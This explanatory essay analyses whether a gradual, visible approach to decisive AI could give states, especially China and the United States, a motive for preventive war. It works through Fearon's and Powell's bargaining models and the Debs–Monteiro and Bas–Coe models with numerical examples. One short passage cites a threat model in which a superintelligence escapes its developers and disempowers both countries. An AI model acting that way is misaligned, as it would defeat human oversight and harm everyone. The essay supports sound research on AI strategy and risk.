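# Preventive-war incentives during a slow, visible approach to decisive AI

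## The question and the terms it uses

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger. Political scientists have mostly studied such wars between states whose armies, economies or nuclear programmes were growing at different speeds. Since the 2010s, some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether advanced AI could cause one, especially between the United States and China, and whether the danger depends on how quickly the AI arrives.

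In its simplest form, the claim is that slow progress toward decisive AI could give states both the time and a reason to go to war. If one country makes a sudden breakthrough and within days has AI that can overpower any opponent, its rivals have no time to react. If it gets there over several years, through a series of improving systems, its rivals have years to watch, worry and act. They might negotiate, speed up their own work, or hack, sabotage or bomb the data centres where the leading country trains its AI. People who work on AI safety have mostly thought of slow progress as safer, and the claim, if true, would complicate that view.

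### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires work at least as good as that of the most competent humans on most tasks, and notes that a few people think AGI is already here. AI could meet the two definitions years apart, which would matter a great deal to a government that had resolved to act when its rival "gets AGI".

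Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Most of the argument about war concerns superintelligence because AGI might leave countries at rough military parity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as countries once did with steam and electricity, and that other countries could then keep up militarily by doing the same.

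A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reader in the book's online reading group, hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, condensed his definition to an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that better drones do not meet this very high standard, because a country that lags a little in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman, who use the term "decisive military advantage", state explicitly that the AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

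Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that nobody can correct any longer. It gives a rival a second motive to attack, though it is usually discussed as a separate danger from war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that a superintelligence that escaped its American makers could disempower both countries, which from China's perspective is no better than American dominance.

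A gradual approach is one in which AI capability rises over years through visible intermediate stages. Many writers call this a slow or continuous takeoff, but they disagree about what "slow" means. Bostrom used it for a passage from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes decades or centuries, while later writers usually mean a few years. By a common economic measure, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be unprecedented. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion of a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports a central prediction of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Three or four years would give states plenty of time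 to plan an air strike but little time to negotiate a treaty.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started up, because Israel's government feared that Iraq would build a nuclear bomb some years later. A preemptive attack is a response to fear that the rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border and Israeli leaders thought war was imminent (historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked). An attack on an unfinished AI project would nearly always be preventive. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for an attack made before the superintelligence exists, whether or not its owner plans any aggression.

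Calls for preventive nuclear war when only the United States had nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to the AI case than Osirak, though no one acted on them. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported such a war and that the mathematician John von Neumann was another prominent advocate. The United States would have attacked to keep its lead, so a leading country that fears a coming shift in power can be tempted to attack, as a trailing one can.

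### Why a gradual approach looked safer

The advantages Bostrom saw in a slow takeoff were mostly institutional. People could try different policies in turn and train new experts, and nations that feared an arms race would have time to negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. In a takeoff lasting hours or days, the outcome could be settled before anyone noticed anything. However, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable and expected an explosive transition.

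In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for the opposite forecast. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI itself. The slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. On this view, a "slow" takeoff brings large effects sooner, because weaker systems start changing the economy before the strongest ones exist. By the time AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone, its importance should be obvious, researchers should have had some chance to test safety methods on real systems, and policymakers should have had time to understand what is going on. Christiano added that all this might take only a few years and that people could easily waste them.

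This argument doesn't restrict who can use the time. If policymakers can see what AI is about to do, so can foreign intelligence services, and one possible response is a strike. Christiano came close to making this point four years earlier, in the discussion of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace hosted. Some participants worried that an AI project might grow rich and then seize other people's resources. Christiano thought it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its own assets "confiscated by force". He was discussing firms, but the same reasoning applies to states, except that no police force can confiscate a nuclear power's data centres.

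Christiano's picture is also partly reassuring, because if several countries have systems nearly as good as the best one, nobody has a decisive lead and there is less to fight over. In the same discussion he wrote that, without rapid changes in capability, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. This probably explains why people who expected gradual progress gave little attention to the war problem. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly typical of the more careful writing. It argues that slow takeoff seems more likely to end well overall but is not unambiguously safer.

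It is also unclear how much warning a gradual approach would give. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI progress can be steady for years while the AI part is still too small to affect the total, so world output barely changes until AI is close to transformative. A government that watched economic statistics would therefore learn very late. Preventive attack is more likely to be considered by a government that watched the laboratories, chips and power supply, because it would learn much earlier.

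### How the worry about attack entered the literature

Shulman and Armstrong made half of the argument in 2011. They supposed that AI would at some point speed up its own development (an "intelligence explosion"). A lead of a few months could then amount to many generations of technology, enough, they thought, for the leading country to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. They inferred that states would have strong incentives to race, and would gain a great deal from arms control if they could verify it. They did not consider whether the country that was behind might attack.

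Bostrom wrote that an outsider might step in before the takeoff began if it believed a particular project was close to success, and that a dominant foreign power might shut down a project that showed signs of takeoff. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the historical point that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They also cite him for the view that states would be most likely to risk such a war if they could see an intelligence explosion under way on the other side. According to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 28*, one benefit he expected from international collaboration was less damage from conflict over the race.

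The fullest early statement of the worry is Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, dated December 2024 and posted in January 2025. It argues against the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence through a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman adopt two assumptions from supporters of the race: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to whoever gets it first, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If both are true, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their existence, since it would make their nuclear deterrents ineffective. All-out war with the United States would also threaten their existence. But a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by cyber means or with conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, might not escalate, and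 a state that thought it could erase the American lead this way might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

They see three ways a country could race without a significant risk of war, and find none of them promising. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. Second, it might keep the project secret, which seems unlikely given how much energy, equipment and staff the work needs. Third, its rivals might think they have a good enough chance of winning, which implies a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

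Katzke and Futerman say their argument is conditional, in that they assume the racers' premises and do not defend them. They think a slowly growing lead would probably never become decisive, partly because rivals would keep up and partly because rivals would see where things were heading and interfere. On their account, then, slow growth invites attack while also making a decisive lead less likely. The worry about preventive war therefore has force only if progress is slow enough for rivals to notice but speeds up enough at the end for them to fear a decisive lead.

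IAPS describes one such path, in which a small lead persists for years until one side automates AI research. The lead then widens rapidly, until that side can interfere with the other's projects and build up an economic and eventually a military advantage. A rival that foresees this has its best chance to act before the lead starts to widen. Much of the later debate starts from some version of this picture, including the proposal to build deterrence on threats of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

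### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States has a narrow lead in AI. The strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by some months. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's promise that the country will go on leading China and his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration has pledged to remove regulation that it sees as an obstacle. China's official ambition, set out in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, is to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is not the same as racing to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives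 to set up a channel for further talks. But CNAS also advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so American analysts, at least, are thinking about preventive action by the leading side.

### What would have to be true

A gradual approach ends in a preventive attack only if several conditions hold together, and this alone is a reason for some caution about the claim. For illustration, five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold about 17% of the time. But the conditions are more likely to hold together than if they were independent, because a leader who is convinced that superintelligence would be decisive will also spend more on watching the rival and accept worse consequences from an attack. Gradual progress makes a rival's project easier to see and leaves more time to prepare an attack, but it also gives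 those behind a better chance to catch up peacefully.

The conditions are these:

- A large expected shift in power. The would-be attacker has to expect to be much weaker later if it does nothing, and to doubt any promise the rival makes about how it will use its strength (the commitment problem). CNAS is sceptical about the size of the shift, because a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and weapons, and sometimes that might not work.
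- Visibility. The attacker has to see the shift coming while there is still time to stop it. IAPS expects China to monitor American development closely. CNAS allows that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor an observable one.
- Belief in decisiveness. A shift that is merely large leaves the loser with its nuclear deterrent and a chance to recover, so the people who order attacks have to believe that this one would be final. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who have never seen such a system are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.
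- A workable attack. Sabotage or bombing has to set the rival back far enough to be worth the trouble, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks, the least provocative option, would do so.
- A tolerable cost. The attacker has to prefer the likely retaliation to the future it is trying to avoid. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

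## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

Much of the writing on AI and preventive attack takes its reasoning from an article about war in general, *Rationalist Explanations for War* by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon asked why states ever fight when war harms both sides. Both would have done better to agree at the start to whatever settlement ends the war. Explaining a war between sensible governments therefore requires explaining why they failed to make that deal.

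In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. The same holds when the sides are unequal. If one state would win a war with probability p, and would lose a by fighting while its opponent would lose b (both as shares of what they are disputing), both prefer peace whenever the first state's share lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. A state that would almost certainly win should get nearly everything, but by negotiating it avoids the losses of war.

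A state that is growing stronger doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its rival concessions now and promise more later. If war comes anyway, something must have stopped it from offering enough. The simple explanation often given for preventive war, that a state attacks because its rival is growing and might attack it later, therefore seems incomplete.

Fearon found two convincing obstacles of this kind. One is private information. Governments know things about their own strength that others don't, and they have reasons to exaggerate or hide it, so each side may ask for too much. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight, but they couldn't prove it without giving away how they planned to win. AI could make this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI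 capability the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two states might each go to war expecting to win. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers come largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If that is right, slow progress prolongs this danger.

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both governments know everything about each other.

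### The commitment problem, step by step

The rising state is the one whose relative strength is growing, and the declining state is its rival. A state can be rising even if it is already the stronger one. If an American project were close to superintelligence, the United States would be the rising state and China the declining one.

In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, which could be territory, trade or influence. A benefit one period away is worth δ (delta) times as much to them as the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient states. A benefit of 1 in every period for ever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 10 if δ is 0.9. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes the whole benefit from then on. The rising state would win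 with probability p₁ if war came now, and with a higher probability, p₂, in any later period. War causes the declining state a one-time loss of c.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, a war in the next period would be worth only (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state can do this sum as well, and it will demand just enough to leave its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting. So from the next period on, peace is worth no more to the declining state than that weaker war. In the meantime, the most that the rising state can offer is the whole of this period's benefit, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

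1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling gives Fearon's condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

On the left, p₂ is the rising state's chance of winning after the shift, discounted by δ because the loss lies in the future. Its chance today is p₁, and the higher that is, the less its rival can gain by attacking now. The right side is the declining state's cost of war, c, reduced by two factors of (1 − δ). The first converts a single payment into an amount per period. The second arises because the rising state will exploit its rival's fear of war by demanding more as soon as it can. The declining state saves c by keeping the peace today but has to give up an equivalent amount next period, so its net saving is only c − δc.

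In this model, the declining state may attack because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It doesn't expect to be attacked, and neither state is greedy, mistaken or suspicious of the other's character. The declining state would accept a permanent promise of good terms, and the rising state would offer one to avoid being attacked while weak. But both know that the rising state would later have reason to break the promise, and no court or police force could enforce it.

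Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon doesn't think this commitment problem caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war. The problem would probably work similarly with AI, making governments more willing to take risks in a crisis that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

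### One jump compared with five steps

Suppose δ is 0.9 and war would cost the declining state 3, or 30% of everything the two sides could ever divide. The right side of the condition is then 3 × 0.01, or 0.03. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.50 to 0.95 in one period, the left side is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.355. That is far above 0.03, so the declining state attacks. (With costs this high, the formula would have the rising state later demand 1.25, more than there is. If it can demand only the whole benefit, waiting is worth 1 to the declining state and fighting is worth 2, so it still attacks.)

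Now let the same rise take five periods. No step meets the condition:

| Period | Rising state's chance now | Chance next period | δp₂ − p₁ (war if above 0.03) | Declining state's share this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.022 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.023 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.023 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.022 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.025 | 0% |

The last column shows the smallest share of the benefit that keeps the declining state from fighting. The rising state hands over more than nine-tenths for two periods and about a third in the next. After that, the declining state is too weak for war to be worthwhile, so it gets nothing. Its early gains add up to 2, which is what it could have expected from fighting at the start.

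In this model, the motive for war comes from the speed of the shift. With even starting odds and these values of δ and c, the rising state can avert war through concessions as long as its chance of winning grows by less than about nine percentage points per period. This runs against the worry that a gradual approach to decisive AI invites preventive war. A slow approach gives the declining state more time to attack but less reason to, because the rising state can compensate it for each small loss as it comes.

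In this example, the declining state accepts peace because the benefits it gets now make up for getting none later. That's reasonable if the two states are dividing trade or fishing grounds, but a government that expects to lose its independence may not think that two very good years make up for it.

### Powell's general condition

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that Fearon's result is one case of something broader. Let B be the total value of everything two rivals could divide, now and later. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and the declining side could each expect to get by fighting at time t. Fighting destroys something, so M₁ and M₂ add up to less than B, and the difference is what the two sides save by keeping the peace. Powell's condition for a breakdown is

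δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Peace fails if what the rising side can expect to get by fighting grows in one period by more than war would destroy. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the total benefits B are worth 10, and war would destroy a fifth of them. At even odds, each side can expect 4 from fighting. If the rising side's chance of winning then jumps to 0.95, it can expect 7.6 from fighting next period, which is worth 6.84 today. This gain of 2.84 is more than the 2 that war would destroy, so war follows. If war would destroy three-tenths of the benefits instead, the gain is about 2.5 and the loss is 3, so the condition for war is not met.

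That doesn't guarantee peace, because Powell assumes the declining state gets the best deal its rival could credibly offer. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting, which makes war more likely. Fearon's model seems closer to how a state with superintelligence would bargain.

Powell finds the same mechanism in three seemingly different kinds of war. In a preventive war, power shifts because one side is growing stronger. In a preemptive war, whoever strikes first has an advantage, so a state that keeps talking gives its opponent that advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. The mechanism also appears when states bargain over a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, because each concession weakens the side that makes it.

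For very patient states, Powell's condition for preventive war reduces to whether the rising side's chance of winning will jump by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so on this account such a war would never be worth starting. That looks reassuring for countries with nuclear weapons.

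But the rule assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today, and a decisive strategic advantage means that it wouldn't be. If the holder could disarm its rival at almost no cost, it could take everything, and the rival would have nothing left to bargain with. Suppose again that δ is 0.9 and the odds are even, and that war today would destroy half of the benefits. Fighting now is worth 2.5 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1, the whole of this period's benefit with nothing afterwards. So it fights, although an ordinary shift in the odds would never have made it do so. This is why so much depends on whether AI would be decisive, as opposed to merely very useful in a war. (It also matters that the model always gives a war a winner. If a nuclear exchange would leave nothing worth winning, fighting is worth close to zero and the motive disappears.)

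Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, proved that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause a war, sometimes only after a delay. The rising side can give up at most the whole benefit in each period, and a long series of small losses can add up to more than these concessions can cover. Suppose war would destroy only a tenth of the benefits, with δ still at 0.9. By Powell's condition, a rise in the rising side's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.65 doesn't cause war on its own, and neither does a rise from 0.65 to 0.76. But the two in succession do, because the best peace the declining side could hope for is worth 4.46, while fighting at once is worth 4.50. Gradual change therefore protects less well when the attacker thinks an attack would destroy little, as it might if it were considering covert sabotage.

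A long approach could also give states a reason to fight that is unrelated to shifting odds. Powell notes that deterring an enemy year after year is expensive, and that a state may prefer to remove the threat if a war would cost less than an endless build-up. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race that took up a growing part of two economies for a decade might lead leaders to think similarly, and this pressure would grow the longer the race lasted.

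### Smooth progress and sudden steps in power

All these models are about military power, while forecasts of slow takeoff are about AI capabilities. AI can improve smoothly and still change the balance of power in one step.

A technology can improve at a constant rate while nearly all the resulting change in power comes at the end. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious case. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and its rival's ability to destroy them in a surprise attack grows by ten percentage points a year, starting from nothing. After nine years 20 warheads would survive, enough to destroy 20 cities, so the rival would still be very reluctant to attack. After the tenth year none would survive, and the country could no longer deter an attack with them.

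In Powell's analysis of bargaining over territory, the two sides never fight if each small transfer of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, because the rising side can always make a demand that its rival prefers to war. But bargaining can break down when they reach a mountain pass that changes the odds a great deal. If war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, the step in the odds must again be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain.

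Whether AI would produce a sudden shift of this size is disputed. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be decisive only if it produced one, and Fearon himself now argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Sudden shifts have usually come from a decision to build something, not from economic growth. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on what happens when a state can't be sure whether its rival has made such a decision.

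A declining state that expects a step may not gain by attacking early. Suppose that the jump from 0.50 to 0.95 will come at some unknown time, and keep δ at 0.9 and c at 3. Until the jump comes, the declining state can still fight at even odds, and the rising state can still offer it enough to wait. Fighting is the better choice only if the jump has a more than 44% chance of coming in the next period. A government in this position should watch closely and wait to attack until the step looks near. This fits Krainin's finding that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Gradual progress towards a sudden step could therefore give years of peace followed by a short and very dangerous period, provided that the government can tell when the step is close. A government that couldn't tell, or that doubted an attack would still work later, would have reason to act sooner.

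### Whether the leader could concede enough

In the five-step example, the rising state gives away more than 90% of the benefit while the two sides are still about equal. It is hard to imagine an American president offering China anything like this because of what an AI system might do in a few years. Domestic politics could make such an offer even harder. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country if winning would help the faction stay in office.

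Money may also be the wrong kind of concession. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of the source of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals make matching territorial gains. With AI, this could mean sharing chips or models, or slowing down. A country could let a rival have more chips gradually, but a trained model is harder to share that way because anyone with a full copy can use all of it. Handing over a powerful enough model would itself cause the kind of sudden shift in power that the two sides were trying to avoid.

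That leaves promises about the future. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to them. States normally keep agreements partly because other countries would punish cheating by cutting trade or military cooperation. This check is already weak, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage would escape it entirely because nobody could constrain it. Its rivals' sovereignty would then depend on its goodwill, so attacking first might be rational and in their interest. Delaney stresses that they would much prefer another country having superintelligence to risking nuclear war if its owner could somehow guarantee to share the resulting wealth and leave other countries alone. He thinks the most valuable thing anyone could do is find ways to make such guarantees credible. Two possibilities are better lie detection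 for leaders who sign treaties and AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others.

Delaney estimates that a country which alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and much of the argument depends on this number. One reader of the post, who had also looked into the question, put the chance below 10%, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably eliminate a nuclear deterrent. Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that arrived slowly and attracted little notice. If governments see it that way, they won't expect a large shift in power and the commitment problem won't arise, whether or not they are right.

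In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain in more detail why an American promise would be hard to believe. Today's incentives may mean little to a country that has become far more powerful. For example, a financial penalty that looks huge now could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Intentions can also change, because leaders are replaced and overwhelming power may tempt people who are new to it. In Fearon's model, the problem arises even though motives never change, so in reality it may be worse than the formula suggests.

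The United States also cannot prove its good intentions just by making a large sacrifice up front. A country that planned to dominate others would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would be at least as willing to make that sacrifice. Patell and Guest conclude that only losses that depend on later behaviour could change its choice, and these would have to outweigh an enormous prize.

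They are less pessimistic once they stop assuming that the rival is sure of what is coming. A real government would doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states. It might also expect to catch up later. If these doubts bring a rival fairly close to choosing peace, an imperfect promise could be enough to prevent war. I expect this to hold for most of a gradual approach, and to be least true near the end, when the doubts would be shrinking.

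### Dividing the prize

Bargaining also fails if the thing in dispute can't be split. Fearon accepts this as a logical possibility but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can usually trade one issue against another or pay each other. The wealth from advanced AI looks easy to divide. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to AGI in which an accident would ruin everyone, finds a level of prize-sharing at which the race stops being winner-takes-all. The players could set that level through windfall clauses, which are advance promises to share the gains. Military dominance is much harder to divide, since two countries can't both dominate each other. They could each keep a working nuclear deterrent, but the leader would then have to give up the decisive advantage that racers hope to win.

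If a prize can't be split, rivals can still draw lots for it. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allot construction contracts among families. Delaney uses the idea in a footnote as a reason to think that indivisible prizes seldom explain war. Powell argues more generally that war is itself a lottery, but one that destroys lives and property, so both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing. If two equal rivals fight over a prize and destroy 30% of it, each gets 35% of its original value on average, compared with 50% from drawing lots.

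The loser of the draw gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 35% of the prize to it, so it has a strong incentive to ignore the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. With superintelligence, the incentive would last a long time, because the winner would get only the right to build the system. Building it might take years, during which the loser would still have its missiles and hackers.

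## What rivals can see, and when they would act

A government that plans to attack only when a rival gets close to decisive AI has to know how close the rival is. Better information could make war more or less likely. A government that can see a shift in power coming has time to stop it by force, but the rival, knowing this, may decide not to start its programme. Two models of arms programmes, both designed for nuclear weapons, give different results, and the reason they differ is important for AI.

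### When open arming prevents war

Sudden shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to build something, so fear of attack may prevent them. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that there is no war if rivals can see the decision perfectly, because a state doesn't arm if arming would provoke an attack. War becomes possible when a state can hope to arm in secret and finish before its rival responds. The rival knows about this temptation and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

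Their model has two periods. In the first, one state (the target) chooses whether to pay a cost k to arm, which would make it stronger in the second. The other state (the deterrer) detects arming with probability s, and then either attacks or offers terms. Let G be the present value of what the target would gain from its new strength, which is also what the deterrer would lose. Let C be what a preventive war would destroy. In simplified notation, any one of the conditions that Debs and Monteiro set out is enough for peace:

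- G ≤ k. Arming costs more than it brings in, so the target doesn't arm.
- G ≤ C. A preventive war would cost the deterrer more than the shift in power would, so the target may arm but the deterrer puts up with it.
- (1 − s)G ≤ k. The target keeps its gain only if nobody notices it arming, and the chance of that is too small to justify the price.

Suppose that G is 40, k is 10 and C is 20. Arming is then worthwhile if it goes unnoticed, and attacking is worthwhile if the target is arming. If the deterrer has at least a 75% chance of detecting arming, the target stays unarmed, because it would expect to keep at most a quarter of 40, which is 10, the same as k.

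Below 75%, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the target never armed, the deterrer would never attack without evidence, and the target could then gain by arming. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack. The only stable outcome is for both to be somewhat unpredictable, with these chances:

| Deterrer's chance of detecting arming | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Chance of war with a target that has not armed |
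|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 17% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 29% |
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 38% |

The exact figures deserve little weight, as does the abruptness with which war appears below 75%. But once detection is unreliable, making it worse greatly raises the risk of attacking a state that has done nothing, while adding little to the total risk of war. The obvious example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. David Lake, a political scientist who had also written about that war, replied to the article on the blog Duck of Minerva. He singled out as its main innovation the time lag between arms spending and its effect on the odds of victory, which gives the other side a chance to attack.

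AI progress is partly economic growth that no government chose, such as companies finding language models useful, and partly a series of decisions. Somebody will have to decide, for example, whether to start an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The hopeful result that openness prevents war applies best to decisions like that one, and only if rivals can see them.

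### Attacking only when success looks near

A nuclear programme takes years, so a state worried about a rival's programme can wait before attacking. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models how long it will wait. The programme has two stages. In each period, the programme has some chance of completing its current stage, and the watching state has some chance of learning which stage the programme is in. If the state learns that the programme has reached the second stage, it attacks at once. If it learns that the programme is still in the first, it becomes less suspicious. If it learns nothing, it grows more suspicious each period and may eventually attack without proof.

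This behaviour depends on several conditions, set out in Bas and Coe's online appendix. The expected loss of power must be large enough, compared with the costs of war, to make attacking a second-stage programme worthwhile, but not so large that the watcher would attack at the outset. The two states must also be unable to make a deal to stop the programme, and everyone must know immediately if the rival succeeds.

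How fast suspicion grows depends on how hard the last stage is. Suppose a programme has two stages, each with a 10% chance of completion per year. After five years without news, the watcher should put the chance that the programme is in its second stage at 33%. After ten years the figure is 50%, and with enough silence it becomes nearly certain. But if the second stage has a 30% chance of completion per year, the figure is only 20% after five years and never goes above 26%, because a rival that had got that far would probably have finished already, and the watcher would have heard.

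A nuclear test is hard to miss, but a laboratory could run a decisive AI system for weeks without telling anyone. A government that fears this can't conclude from silence that its rival has not succeeded.

The historical record fits fairly well with the idea of waiting. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes Bas and Coe's test, which used 219 cases and left out countries already at war with each other. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6% when intelligence agencies thought a programme might succeed within four years, and 1.9% when they thought it further off. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first situation. These percentages rest on few attacks, and the intelligence estimates are mostly American, even where Israel or another state was the likely attacker. Bas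 and Coe also had to judge what counted as a preventive attack. For example, they left out American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because the strikes were meant to punish Iraq and the nuclear facilities they hit were known to be inactive.

In this model, better monitoring nearly always reduces mistaken wars, in which the watcher attacks a programme that is still in its first stage. But it often increases the total risk of war, because the watcher more often catches the programme in its second stage. For example, suppose a patient watcher never attacks on suspicion alone, and the second stage has a 20% chance of completion per period. If the watcher's chance of learning the stage rises from 20% to 80% per period, the rival's chance of getting the weapon falls from 56% to 24%, and the chance of war rises from 44% to 76%.

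The result reverses if the watcher is nervous. Suppose it attacks after a single period without news, and both stages have a 20% chance of completion. The same improvement in monitoring then lowers the chance of war from about 95% to 89%, because the watcher sometimes learns from good intelligence that it can wait. The extra time raises the rival's chance of success from about 5% to 11%.

A state watching a rival will wait less time before attacking if it expects to lose a lot of power or if war would require little sacrifice. Both conditions seem relevant here, because the feared loss from superintelligence is about as large as a loss can be, and governments may think sabotage would require little sacrifice.

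### Why the two models disagree

Good visibility prevents war in Debs and Monteiro's model but often causes it in Bas and Coe's, mainly because arming costs something only in the first. There, a state that expects to be caught saves money by not arming. In Bas and Coe's model, investing is free and the watching state doesn't punish the early stage, so its rival always keeps going. Better monitoring then changes only whether the watching state attacks before the rival gets the weapon.

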